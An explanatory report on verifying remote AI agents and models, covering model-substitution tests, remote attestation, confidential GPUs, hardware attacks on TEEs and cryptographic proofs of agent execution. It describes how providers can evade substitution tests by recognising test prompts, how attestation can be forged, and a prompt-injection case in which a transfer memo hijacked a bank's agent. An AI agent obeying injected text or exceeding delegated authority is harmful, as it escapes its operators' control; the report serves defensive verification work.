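Light compression changes a model's answers so little that the text alone may not reveal it. Cai and colleagues trained software to tell the answers of full models from those of copies compressed to eight bits per weight, and it was right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Standard benchmarks were hardly better at telling the two apart. On one of them, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its compressed version scored 77.84%.

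The test by Gao and colleagues was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions than at detecting heavier compression. Cai and colleagues report that on smaller models it caught compression less than 20% of the time. A test can have a median detection rate of 77.4% and still perform this poorly in some cases.

A provider can make a large difference between two models look small by replacing the model for only some requests. Suppose that Alder-70B picks the number 7 in 40% of its answers and the substitute picks it in 60%. The table shows how many answers the host needs for the expected gap to reach three standard errors, if it already knows Alder-70B's 40% rate exactly.

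| Share of requests sent to the substitute | How often the service picks 7 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 54 |
| 50% | 50% | 216 |
| 10% | 42% | 5,400 |

If the gap is ten times smaller, the host needs 100 times as many answers. Cai and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment where a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, and the test detected it no more often than it would have raised a false alarm. Miao and colleagues can also estimate the share of requests that a relay diverts, and the estimates improve with more requests, but so far they have shown this only in simulations where the share stays constant.

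Some services return log probabilities with each answer, which make it easier to check which model is running. They show how likely each token was under the model, and can reveal that the model has been compressed. They also vary slightly with the hardware and software, so the host has to allow for small differences. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed didn't offer log probabilities, and a dishonest provider can stop returning them.

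A host with its own copy of the model can get some of the same benefit without the provider's help. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test of how highly the host's copy ranks the tokens in the service's answers. If the service runs the same model, the results should be spread evenly over the scale, with no cluster of unlikely choices. The host can't use this test to check a relay that claims to sell a closed model, because it can't run that model itself.

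A provider that recognises the test can answer it with the genuine model and use a different model for other requests. For example, it might send well-known exam questions, or any prompt that arrives 50 times in a row, to the genuine model. The host can make the test harder to recognise by writing its own prompts, spreading them over several days and accounts, and mixing them with ordinary requests.

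Even an accurate result applies only to the service the host tested. If Larch says procurement-7 uses Alder-70B through a certain provider, the host can test that provider and confirm that it serves Alder-70B, but Larch may still have connected the agent to another model. The host could send test questions to procurement-7 itself, but the agent's instructions would affect its answers, and Larch could have the agent forward those questions to the genuine Alder-70B.

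## How remote attestation works

When the host tests procurement-7 by asking it questions, the answers come from a machine that Larch Analytics controls. Remote attestation gives the host evidence from the machine's processor, which Larch doesn't control. The processor signs a record of the software that the machine loaded, using a key that traces back to a secret inside the chip. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes this as proof that a program is running as expected, for a verifier who can't inspect the machine.

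The software usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the machine's owner can't read the memory or change the programs inside the TEE.

Suppose Larch runs procurement-7 and Alder-70B in a TEE at another cloud provider. The agent orders 256 chips from the host, which accepts orders only from a version of the agent that it has reviewed and that runs on the published weights.

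### Who takes part

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published as the IETF's RFC 9334, sets out the roles in an attestation. It provides common terms for many kinds of hardware but doesn't define a message format.

| Role | What it does | In Larch's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The machine that runs procurement-7 |
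| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce honest evidence | The makers of the processor and the graphics chips |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the digests of approved software | The chip makers for firmware, Alder's developer for the weights, Larch for the agent |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | A service that the host runs or trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's result | The host |

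A host can be both verifier and relying party, but many hosts will leave verification to a specialist because each chip maker has its own evidence format. The specialist can report all its results in one format, which is the only one the host needs to understand.

The result can reach the host in two ways. In the passport method, Larch's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result and shows it to several hosts. Alternatively, the machine gives its evidence to the host, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport method requires fewer queries, but the host has to decide how old a result it will accept.

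### One exchange with sample digests

Here the host acts as its own verifier. Real digests have 64 characters or more, so two-digit numbers stand in for them.

1. The host picks a random nonce, 5821, and sends it to Larch's machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* uses a 32-byte nonce for the same purpose.
2. The machine already has a record of its software. As it started, each layer computed the digest of the next layer before running it and added that digest to a running value.
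3. Software inside the TEE creates a key pair for its connection to the host. It gives the processor the nonce and the digest of the public key.
4. The processor signs a report containing the running value, the nonce, the key's digest and its own firmware version.
5. The host verifies the signature and follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root certificate, of which it has its own copy. It also checks that the maker hasn't revoked any of them.
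6. It checks that the nonce is 5821, that the firmware version has no known flaws, and that the running value matches the one it expects.
7. It decides whether to accept the order. If it does, it accepts the order only over the connection that uses the key in the report.

In this toy version, the machine updates the running value by multiplying it by 10, adding the new digest and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. The third column shows the results for the approved version of Larch's agent, and the fifth shows the results after someone has edited one line of it.

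| Loaded software, in order | Approved digest | Running value | Digest after the edit | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Operating system | 17 | 39 | 17 | 39 |
| Agent program | 63 | 65 | 64 | 66 |
| Alder-70B's weights | 28 | 96 | 28 | 9 |

The host expects 96 and receives 9, so it rejects the order. The machine also sends the list of separate digests, which shows that only the agent program differs. The host can confirm that nobody has altered the list by recalculating the running value from it.

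Larch might try to cheat by altering the operating system so that it always reports 28 for the weights, regardless of which weights it loads. But the firmware measures the operating system before running it. If the altered system has the digest 18, the final value is 2 instead of 96. With numbers this small, Larch could look for a change that brings the final value back to 96, but a real hash function prevents this. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "layered attestation" for this arrangement, in which each layer measures the next before running it. It works only if the lowest layer is very hard to change, because nothing beneath it measures it.

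### Where the reference values come from

The signature shows that the digests are authentic, but the host needs reference values to identify the software they belong to. Alder's developer can publish digests of the weights, and chip makers publish signed lists for their firmware. Larch's agent is harder to identify because it is Larch's own program, so the host has no outside source for its digest.

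Larch could give the host its code to review, but it may not want to if the host sells a competing agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an alternative in which an auditor reads the code and signs a statement about the version with the digest 63. The host can then apply the auditor's findings to any machine that reports 63 without seeing the code, though it has to trust the auditor.

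Reference values also need updating, because even a harmless correction changes the digest. An agent that Larch updates twice a week would need about 100 new reference values a year. The IETF's common format for these values was still a draft in its 2026 list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

### Confidential virtual machines

Older TEEs protected a single program, which developers often had to rewrite. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole rented machine, including its ordinary operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each machine's memory with a separate temporary key, so the cloud provider's administrators see only scrambled data.

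On Intel's processors, a component called the TDX module measures the virtual machine while creating it. According to *PAL*M* (2026), the resulting report covers the machine's starting image, the TDX module itself and any data the machine adds later. The processor protects this report with a code that only the same processor can check. Another Intel component then signs the report with an attestation key, and Intel's certificate for that key lets someone elsewhere check the report (*EnclaveX*, 2026).

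### Confidential graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the CPU's memory encryption doesn't cover, so Nvidia's H100 and later chips have their own confidential mode. Nvidia has published few details about this mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works from intercepted traffic between the software and the chip.

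Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to produce its attestation key. Software in the confidential virtual machine then checks the GPU as follows:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, from the GPU's attestation key up to Nvidia's root. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied the chain.
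2. It asks Nvidia whether any certificate has been revoked. The answer to such a query can include a nonce of its own, as NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains, so nobody can replay an old answer that the certificate was good.
3. It obtains the GPU's signed report, which has 64 records for parts such as firmware and settings.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions.
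5. It compares each record with the permitted values. If one doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work. The cloud provider could still tap the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU, so the two agree on keys and encrypt the data they send each other.

The protection depends on the model of GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. Alder-70B takes up 140 GB and an H100 holds 80 GB, so Larch would need at least two H100s, which would have to exchange data securely through the host machine instead of over the direct links. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation encrypts both the memory and the links.

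### Tying the two reports together

The virtual machine and the GPU each have a valid report, but the host also needs to know that they belong to the same system. Otherwise Larch could send genuine reports from its virtual machine and from a GPU in another building, while running the model on a third chip for which it sent no report.

The processor's report has a field for data that the virtual machine supplies. The machine obtains the GPU's report, computes its digest and puts the digest and the host's nonce in this field. The processor then signs the report, including the field. Larch couldn't swap in a different GPU report afterwards, because its digest would be different.

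This makes the processor's report the main one, and the host has to check it first. The virtual machine's software collects the GPU report, so the host can rely on the two reports together only if that software is on its approved list. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on clusters of machines, likewise treats the processor as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report. Intel advises customers to attest both together because a GPU relies on the processor's TEE to control what reaches it. Intel's verification service sends the GPU evidence to Nvidia and copies Nvidia's verdict into a token that Intel signs, so a host that accepts the token relies on both companies.

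*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard form for a joint attestation result for Intel virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The result describes the system only as it was when the machine collected the evidence. If someone later adds a GPU, the result no longer applies. The July version of the IETF draft requires the provider to block such changes or attest everything again.

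### Who proves what to whom

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who don't trust the cloud provider. According to Gu and colleagues, the design assumes an adversary who may control the operating system that runs the virtual machines, have physical access to the server, and remove GPUs or replace their firmware. That adversary is the cloud provider or someone who has broken into its systems. A provider that uses attestation to check a customer is therefore using it in the opposite direction from the one the chip makers intended.

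| | Larch checks its cloud provider | The host checks Larch |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever chose the software |
| What the evidence should show | That the machine is genuine and runs Larch's software unaltered | That Larch's software is the version the host approved |
| Who chooses the reference values | Larch | The host |
| What follows from a pass | Larch sends its data and keys | The host accepts the order |
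| Effect of encrypted memory | Protects Larch's data | Keeps the host from looking inside |

The same report can serve both purposes, because the hardware measures the software in the same way whoever asks. But the encryption that helps Larch as a customer makes the host's task harder if Larch rents the machine from that host. With an ordinary virtual machine, the host could at least inspect the disk in an emergency. To measure how much visibility a host loses, Gu and colleagues read the 16 MB of control registers on an H100 as a cloud administrator might. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million fields returned zero. Apart from error codes, only 1,042 returned anything else.

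The host therefore learns only what Larch has agreed to have measured. For example, if Larch's software measures Alder-70B's weights but no adapters, an adapter could remove the model's safeguards without changing the report. The host has to know which files the software measures before relying on a report. Ideally, it should also require software that loads only what it has measured.

Larch may also be reluctant to reveal too much. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence can help attackers, for example by showing that a machine runs outdated firmware. A customer can reasonably ask the verifier to identify itself before sending it evidence. If Larch refuses to attest at all, the host can decline the order but can't force the hardware to produce a report.

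### A full example: Omega

Omega is a research system for running agents on a cloud that the user doesn't trust. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), Bodea, Misono and colleagues describe a prototype they built on AMD processors and an Nvidia H100. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes Omega as one of the more complete designs for giving agents an attested identity.

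Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine, because a separate machine for each agent took about 18 seconds to start and AMD's processors allow only about 500 machines at once. It separates the agents with the processor's privilege levels. A small program called the trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the platform that manages the agents runs below it, and agents and models run at the lowest, so an agent can't alter the records that the monitor keeps.

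Omega measures software in the order it loads. The processor measures the monitor before the virtual machine starts. The monitor then measures the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform, which is also measured. The monitor contains reference values for the firmware and the platform, and startup stops if either measurement doesn't match. The platform also checks the GPU.

When a user first connects, they send a nonce. Omega creates a key pair for the connection and asks the processor for a report containing the nonce and digests of the GPU's report and the public key. Omega sends the user the processor's report, the GPU's full report and the platform's measurements. Once the user has checked them, the two sides agree on a secret key to encrypt later requests.

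Measuring everything again for each request would be slow, so Omega keeps the digests of parts that haven't changed and adds only new ones. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

| What Omega measures | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, including the GPU | At the start | 8.3 seconds |
| The model | When an application first needs it | 15.6 seconds |
| The agent's code | When the user first calls it | 1.6 seconds |
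| Adapters and the agent provider's policy | When the user first calls the agent | Not reported separately |
| The user's input and policy, and the result | On every request | About 0.2 seconds for input and output |

If a user sent 1,000 requests and Omega measured everything each time, attestation would take 25.7 seconds per request, or more than seven hours in total. With stored digests, attestation takes 25.5 seconds once and then 0.2 seconds per request, or less than four minutes in total. The agent tests used a model with eight billion weights, and a larger model such as Alder-70B would take longer to measure.

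The final report contains digests of the input, the user's policy and the result, the stored digests of the model, adapters and agent policy, and the nonce from the request. For procurement-7, it would show which approved agent and model produced the order for 256 chips, and which rules applied. Because the input and result appear only as digests, Larch could show the report to the host without revealing what its client had asked for. But Omega sends the report to the user who made the request, so Larch would have to forward it, and the host would need a way to supply its own nonce.

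Policies limit what the agent may do, and Omega enforces them outside the agent so that the agent can't switch them off. A policy for procurement-7 might allow it to contact three named hosts and place one order. Bodea and colleagues tested policies against five kinds of attack that used malicious text to misdirect an agent. They found that 90–100% of the attacks succeeded without a policy and none succeeded with one, although for one kind this depended on the user refusing a suspicious request for approval. The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so the result doesn't show how well a policy would stop an attack that the policy's author hadn't foreseen.

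### What Omega assumes

Omega's threat model allows the attacker to control nearly everything around the virtual machine, including the network, the storage and the software that schedules work. Omega treats agents, models, adapters and tools as untrusted until it has measured them. It then assumes that each behaves as its measurement implies, and the threat model does not cover components compromised after measurement. The threat model also excludes physical attacks on the hardware, attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use, and attempts to shut the service down.

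Within those limits, the researchers used a program called Tamarin to prove that if a user accepts a final report, then a genuine Omega system computed the result in the stated configuration, and an attacker on the network knows neither the request nor the answer. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that stores the agents. It covers only the protocol's design, so a programming error in Omega could still break the guarantee.

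The prototype that Bodea and colleagues benchmarked also lacked the privilege-level separation and measured startup that the design depends on. They estimate from a separate test that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the time an agent takes.

### What attestation costs in speed

Encryption causes most of the ongoing slowdown, rather than producing reports. In Omega's tests, the GPU's confidential mode reduced the model's output by less than 3%. Each step of an agent's task took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which use fewer resources but isolate programs less strictly. These comparisons leave out the time spent computing measurements. Omega was 5–20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

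The newer Blackwell GPUs give similar results if engineers set them up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with confidential mode on and off. In confidential mode, running a model was about 1–3% slower with a good configuration and 30–40% slower with some standard ones. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. The study didn't measure attestation itself. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

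The range is wide because the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds each time. In one test, each step of a simulated model needed about 181 commands. Encryption made a step take 2.4 times as long when the software sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it bundled them into one.

If the same percentages held for 256 chips, a 3% loss would be like losing about eight of them, and a 13% loss like losing about 33. A host that requires attestation for a long training run therefore imposes a much larger loss of computing power than one that requires it for an agent placing orders.

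### Attestation compared with documents and databases

Forging a report is much harder than forging a photograph of a passport, because the forger needs a signature from a key inside a real chip or from a key that the chip maker has certified. The signed chip in a modern passport gives similar protection if the host can read it.

Attestation reports are also harder to reuse than some other credentials. Anyone can forward a genuine extract from the company register, and a thief can use a stolen API key from any machine, but a copied attestation report contains an old nonce and refers to a connection key that the thief doesn't have. In Confidential Computing Summit's *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a talk in favour of attestation, the speaker makes the same comparison with stolen access tokens, but acknowledges that there is not yet a portable way to bind attestation to an agent's identity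 across cloud providers. Otsuka and colleagues describe one attempt, CrossGuard, which lets TEEs on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other.

But someone can copy the software instead of the report. If a restricted company obtained procurement-7's program and the published weights, it could load them on its own genuine hardware and get a report with the same digests. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. Similarly, the host has to check the software and also register a key for Larch's own agent or machine.

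Attestation also has a limited advantage in freshness. A register extract may be months old, whereas the processor signs its report after the host sends the nonce. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. If Larch's machine started on 3 March and the host requests a report on 20 June, the digests may still date from March. To get newer digests, the host can require a restart or software that measures files again at intervals. A timestamp wouldn't solve this, and many TEEs have no trusted clock.

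Every check depends on an honest issuer at some point. A company register mostly records what companies report about themselves, so an honest registrar can publish a false owner. A chip maker doesn't have to believe Larch's claims about its software, because the hardware computes the digests. But the host has to trust the maker's design, its factories and its protection of its keys. Only a few companies make these chips, so a leaked signing key at one of them could let attackers forge reports from a large share of the world's confidential machines, while a dishonest registrar affects one country's companies.

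Attestation is therefore the best evidence the host can get of what software a machine loaded, but the attestation report has no field for who owns Larch. If a group in Shenzhen bought Larch, procurement-7 would produce the same digests, and the host would learn of the sale only from ownership records, payment data or Larch itself.

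## What attestation does not prove

Suppose the host has a fresh report with a valid signature, and the running value is 96, the expected value for the approved version of procurement-7 with Alder-70B's published weights. The host still doesn't know who is running the agent or how the agent will respond to the next text it reads. The host also can't be sure that the signing key is still secret.

### Who is running the program

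Since a copied program produces the same digests as the original, the host needs a second credential that ties the machine to a legal person:

1. Software inside the TEE creates a key pair, and the private key never leaves.
2. The processor's report includes a digest of the public key.
3. Larch signs a statement that this public key belongs to its agent, using a company key that the host recorded when Dana Lim opened the account.
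4. The host accepts an order only if the same key appears in the report and in Larch's statement.

A restricted company that had copied the program could produce the report but not the statement. If Larch willingly signed for that company's machine, the check would pass, but the host would at least know to hold Larch responsible.

The main drawback is upkeep, because a restarted machine creates a new key, which needs a new statement. If Larch ran 40 copies and restarted each one weekly, it would need 2,080 statements a year. An identity server could issue them automatically to any Larch machine with the right report. The Confidential Computing Summit talk recommends this, and recommends running the server inside a TEE. Otherwise an intruder who took over the server could enrol machines that don't belong to Larch.

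### What the agent does after it starts

A model with the approved digest still gives different answers to different prompts. The Confidential Computing Summit talk cites a June 2026 case in which a €0.01 transfer hijacked an AI agent at the bank Bunq. The agent followed an instruction in the transfer's memo field.

Attestation doesn't stop someone from tricking a genuine agent, as the talk's appendix acknowledges. The talk therefore goes too far when it claims that an attested system would have made this attack impossible because it seals the path by which text reaches the agent. A sealed path would have delivered the malicious memo unaltered.

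Measurements may not cover instructions that the agent downloads later, just as the container digest behind a workload identity doesn't cover them. If procurement-7 fetches its purchasing rules each morning and somebody raises the limit from 64 chips to 640, the running value is still 96. Larch could have the agent add a digest of the rules to its measurements before using the rules, but the host would then need a new reference value whenever they changed. Tools that run on other companies' machines are harder to cover, because each of those companies would have to provide attestation too.

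The most practical protection is to have a separate program enforce fixed limits on the agent, as Omega does. The host can approve that program's digest and know that procurement-7 can't order more than, for example, 64 chips a day. A tricked agent could still waste up to 64 chips a day. If the laboratory needed more, even an agent that hadn't been tricked would have to wait for a new policy.

### Private and frequently changed models

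Reference values are least useful for a private model that changes often. If Larch fine-tunes Alder-70B every night and supplies the new digests itself, a match shows only that Larch is running the model it chose that day.

*PAL*M* proposes attesting a model's properties. For example, a testing program could load each night's weights in a TEE, ask the model 500 safety questions and produce a signed report linking the score to the weights' digest. The host could then accept any model with a good enough score, and would need a reference value only for the testing program, which would rarely change.

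If each test took two hours on two GPUs, Larch would use 1,460 GPU-hours a year for testing. A good score would also provide little evidence about behaviour the questions don't cover, and if Larch learned the questions, it could train the model to pass.

### Attacks on the hardware

All these remedies depend on the chip protecting its memory and keys. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed several ways to defeat that protection.

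The attack with the widest effect is TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign attestation reports for software that wasn't running in a TEE.

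The attack also defeated Nvidia's protection, without extracting a key from a GPU. The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. The processor's report ties a GPU to a machine, so anyone who can forge that report can claim any GPU. On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine.

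Chip makers have mostly declined to issue fixes for physical attacks. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that three chip makers exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. Intel repeats that position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and applies it to two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, in *More Information Encrypted Memory Frameworks*. AMD rules out a fix for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and for another attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, AMD announces fixes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* for a flaw that it also considers out of scope.

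In the table, SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects single programs.

| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Chip maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Secrecy of SGX memory, including attestation keys | Physical | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory | Physical | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Reliability of Intel's reports and of Nvidia checks that depend on them; secrecy of AMD confidential machines | Physical | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
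| Memory aliasing | Secrecy and integrity of AMD confidential machines | Physical, with administrator privileges | Out of scope, no fix planned |
| Code execution on AMD's security processor | Integrity of a component on which AMD's reports depend | Physical | Out of scope, but AMD released fixes in December 2025 |

Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks like TEE.fail to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

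Other attacks don't require physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious cloud provider can infer data from a confidential virtual machine by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says customers can prevent this by following its guidance when writing their software.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud provider tampers with the motherboard's firmware to read AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack is within the scope of AMD's threat model, which treats that firmware as untrusted.

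### When the party being checked owns the machine

Chip makers exclude physical attacks because they expect the data centre to guard its servers. That expectation is fairly reasonable when Larch rents a machine from a large cloud provider, which would risk its whole business by tampering with customers' servers.

The assumption fails when a host checks Larch and Larch owns the server. Larch could work on the machine for months in a locked room and would need to succeed only once, because the extracted key could sign reports about any software. The equipment would also be cheap compared with what Larch stood to gain. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 256 chips for 14 days cost about $172,000, so $1,000 of equipment is less than 1% of the order.

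Chuang and colleagues found this gap in services already in use. Many blockchain services let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever their machine is. One of them, BuilderNet, uses Intel's TDX to assemble Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

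The host can respond by accepting reports only from machines in data centres that Larch doesn't control. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an ordinary report doesn't show where a machine is, and proposes using timing measurements to recognise a particular GPU and its network location without relying on the maker's keys. More simply, data-centre operators can list the chips in their buildings, and several blockchain services are introducing such lists. But Larch then can't use its own servers, and the host has to trust the data-centre operator.

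If Larch rents the machine from the host itself, Larch has to worry about the host, which knows where the machine is, while Larch has no physical access to it. On Nvidia's B300 systems, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the cloud provider still starts the confidential machines, assigns their GPUs and runs the software that controls the network between them. The customer can check the GPU's protection mode and the network's health only as they appear from inside its own machine.

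### Withdrawing a compromised program or key

If, at 10:05, Larch finds a serious flaw in the approved version of procurement-7, the verifier can delete the reference value within minutes. But the results it has already signed stay valid until they expire, as delegation tokens do. If results last four hours, an agent that attested at 10:04 could keep ordering chips until 14:04. A host that demands a new report with every order avoids this delay but must run the whole check each time. Either way, the host has to decide separately whether to cancel orders the flawed agent has already placed.

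Chip makers can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but only once they know about the leak. A company that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to report it.

Firmware flaws are usually easier to handle, because hosts can require an updated version. The Confidential Computing Summit talk describes this as an advantage of hardware, because each failure leads to a published flaw, a patch and a new attestation. It cites CacheWarp, an attack on AMD's confidential machines that AMD fixed with an update. TEE.fail has no firmware fix, however, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that a report of updated firmware can be false.

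AMD gives each firmware version on a chip its own signing key, so that a machine with old firmware can't pass as an updated one. On Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which the chip derives these keys. An attacker with that secret could make an outdated machine look up to date. To be safe, a host would have to reject every Milan machine, including those that belong to honest customers.

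### Chains of agents across clouds

Attestation becomes harder to use when procurement-7 passes work to an agent on another cloud. There is no portable way to use attestation evidence across clouds and, according to the Confidential Computing Summit talk, no standard for attaching it to each step of a delegation.

Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that agents pass on credentials through chains that organisations rarely verify cryptographically. They describe ARIA, a model that records each delegation as a separate, verifiable relationship. Such a record would help Larch find the agent that exceeded its authority. According to the talk, Uber has built part of this by giving each agent an identity, exchanging tokens at every step and recording which engineer started the chain. But its identity server doesn't run in a TEE, so no hardware evidence supports the identities it issues.

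A chain can also slow revocation. Suppose each credential lasts an hour, and procurement-7 gets one at 10:00. At 10:59 it issues one to a second agent, which issues another to a third at 11:58. If Larch withdraws its approval at 10:05 and nobody checks for withdrawals, the third agent can still act at 12:57. Larch can prevent this by letting no credential outlast the one it came from, so that every credential in the chain expires by 11:00. But longer jobs would then need regular renewals, and an outage at Larch's server could stop the whole chain.

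### Dependence on a few chip makers

A host has to trust root keys that belong mainly to Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Outsiders can't easily check whether that trust is justified, and Gu and colleagues found Nvidia's system difficult to inspect. Intel's SGX and TDX reports both depend on one component that Intel signs, so Chuang and colleagues could forge both kinds with a key from that component.

The host could have Larch run procurement-7 on both an Intel and an AMD machine, check the evidence from each, and accept only orders on which the two copies agree. An attacker would then have to defeat both makers' hardware. But this roughly doubles the computing cost, and two untampered copies may disagree because a model's output is partly random.

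Attestation also makes customers easier to track. Nvidia builds a permanent identity into each GPU, so two hosts that compared certificates could discover they serve the same machine. A separate verifier can check the certificate and give the hosts only the result, but the verifier may then learn which hosts Larch deals with. A list of approved chips worsens the privacy problem, because it works only if someone can recognise each chip.

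### Binding Agent ID

Some designs rely on mathematics where attestation relies on a chip maker's key. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose a system that proves that a particular program ran for a verified person. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a host check a computation without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. In simplified form, a proof that a program ran correctly works like this:

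1. The agent's machine records every step of the program. Each step has to follow from the one before it under the program's rules.
2. The machine encodes the record so that a single false step would spoil many of the encoded entries, say half of them. It then computes a digest of the whole encoding.
3. The digest determines which entries the machine must reveal, so the machine can't choose only the good ones.
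4. The host checks those entries. If half the entries in a false record are bad, 40 random ones will all look good only about once in a trillion attempts (2⁴⁰).
5. Random values mixed into the record keep the revealed entries from exposing private inputs.

Owning the machine doesn't help Larch forge such a proof, because there is no secret key in the hardware to extract.

In Binding Agent ID, a person proves their identity to an approved institution. They can then show that they passed without revealing their name, and register on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent's identifier combines digests of its program and configuration with the person's identifier. The person also signs a separate credential that states what the agent may do and until when.

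Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Stage | What the proof shows | Time to create | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | The user's facial measurements match those in the agent's configuration | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | The configuration matches the registered version | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn of the task | The registered program correctly processed what it received | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
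| Second turn | The same | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | The same | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so the host needs to check only the last. Creating all five took 162 seconds, although the program ran for less than 20 milliseconds at each stage. The measured proofs grew by about 250 KB per stage, contrary to the claim in the paper's appendix that they stay the same size. At that rate, the proof for a task with 100 turns would be about 25 MB. Every change to the agent also needs a blockchain transaction, which costs about a quarter as much as registering the agent.

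Binding Agent ID does not verify a remote model's computation. If procurement-7 calls a model at OpenAI, the proof shows that the answer came from OpenAI's server and that the agent processed it correctly. The proof would still be valid if OpenAI had substituted a cheaper model.

The evidence about the person also seems weaker than the paper suggests. The face check compares two lists of 128 numbers, one from a new photograph and one stored in the configuration. As described, the proof doesn't show that a camera produced the first list. Someone who controlled the machine and had the configuration could submit the stored list as the new one, and the two would match exactly. This gap matters because the paper's threat model allows an attacker to control the machine.

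### VET

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, deal with a different problem: an operator who fakes its own agent's output. They report that developers have already impersonated their agents for financial gain. VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, lets others check an agent's output without trusting whoever runs it. (The paper calls that party the host. In Larch's case it is Larch.)

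Larch would first publish an identity document that lists procurement-7's model and tools and how to check each one's answers. The document's digest is the agent's identifier. This identifier doesn't name a legal person, so the cloud host would still need a separate credential to link the agent to Larch.

The trace records the model's answers and the agent's calls to tools. Larch attaches a proof to each step, and the cloud host checks every proof and confirms that the steps fit together. The result is only as strong as the weakest proof. For models that an agent reaches over the internet, Grigor and colleagues recommend Web Proofs, which work like this:

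1. Larch's machine and an outside service called a notary jointly open an encrypted connection to the model's provider. Neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The provider answers as usual and doesn't need to change its systems.
3. Only Larch's machine can read the exchange. The notary signs a digest-like summary of it without seeing the text.
4. Larch reveals the parts that the cloud host needs, but can hide its API key and private prompts.
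5. The cloud host checks the notary's signature and confirms that the request follows the format in the identity document.

An alternative is to send the request through a relay inside a TEE, which then attests to the exchange. The relay is faster, but it handles the API key and prompts unencrypted. Grigor and colleagues measured both methods with five models:

| Model | Direct call | TEE relay | Web Proof, 1st call | Web Proof, 32nd call |
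|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
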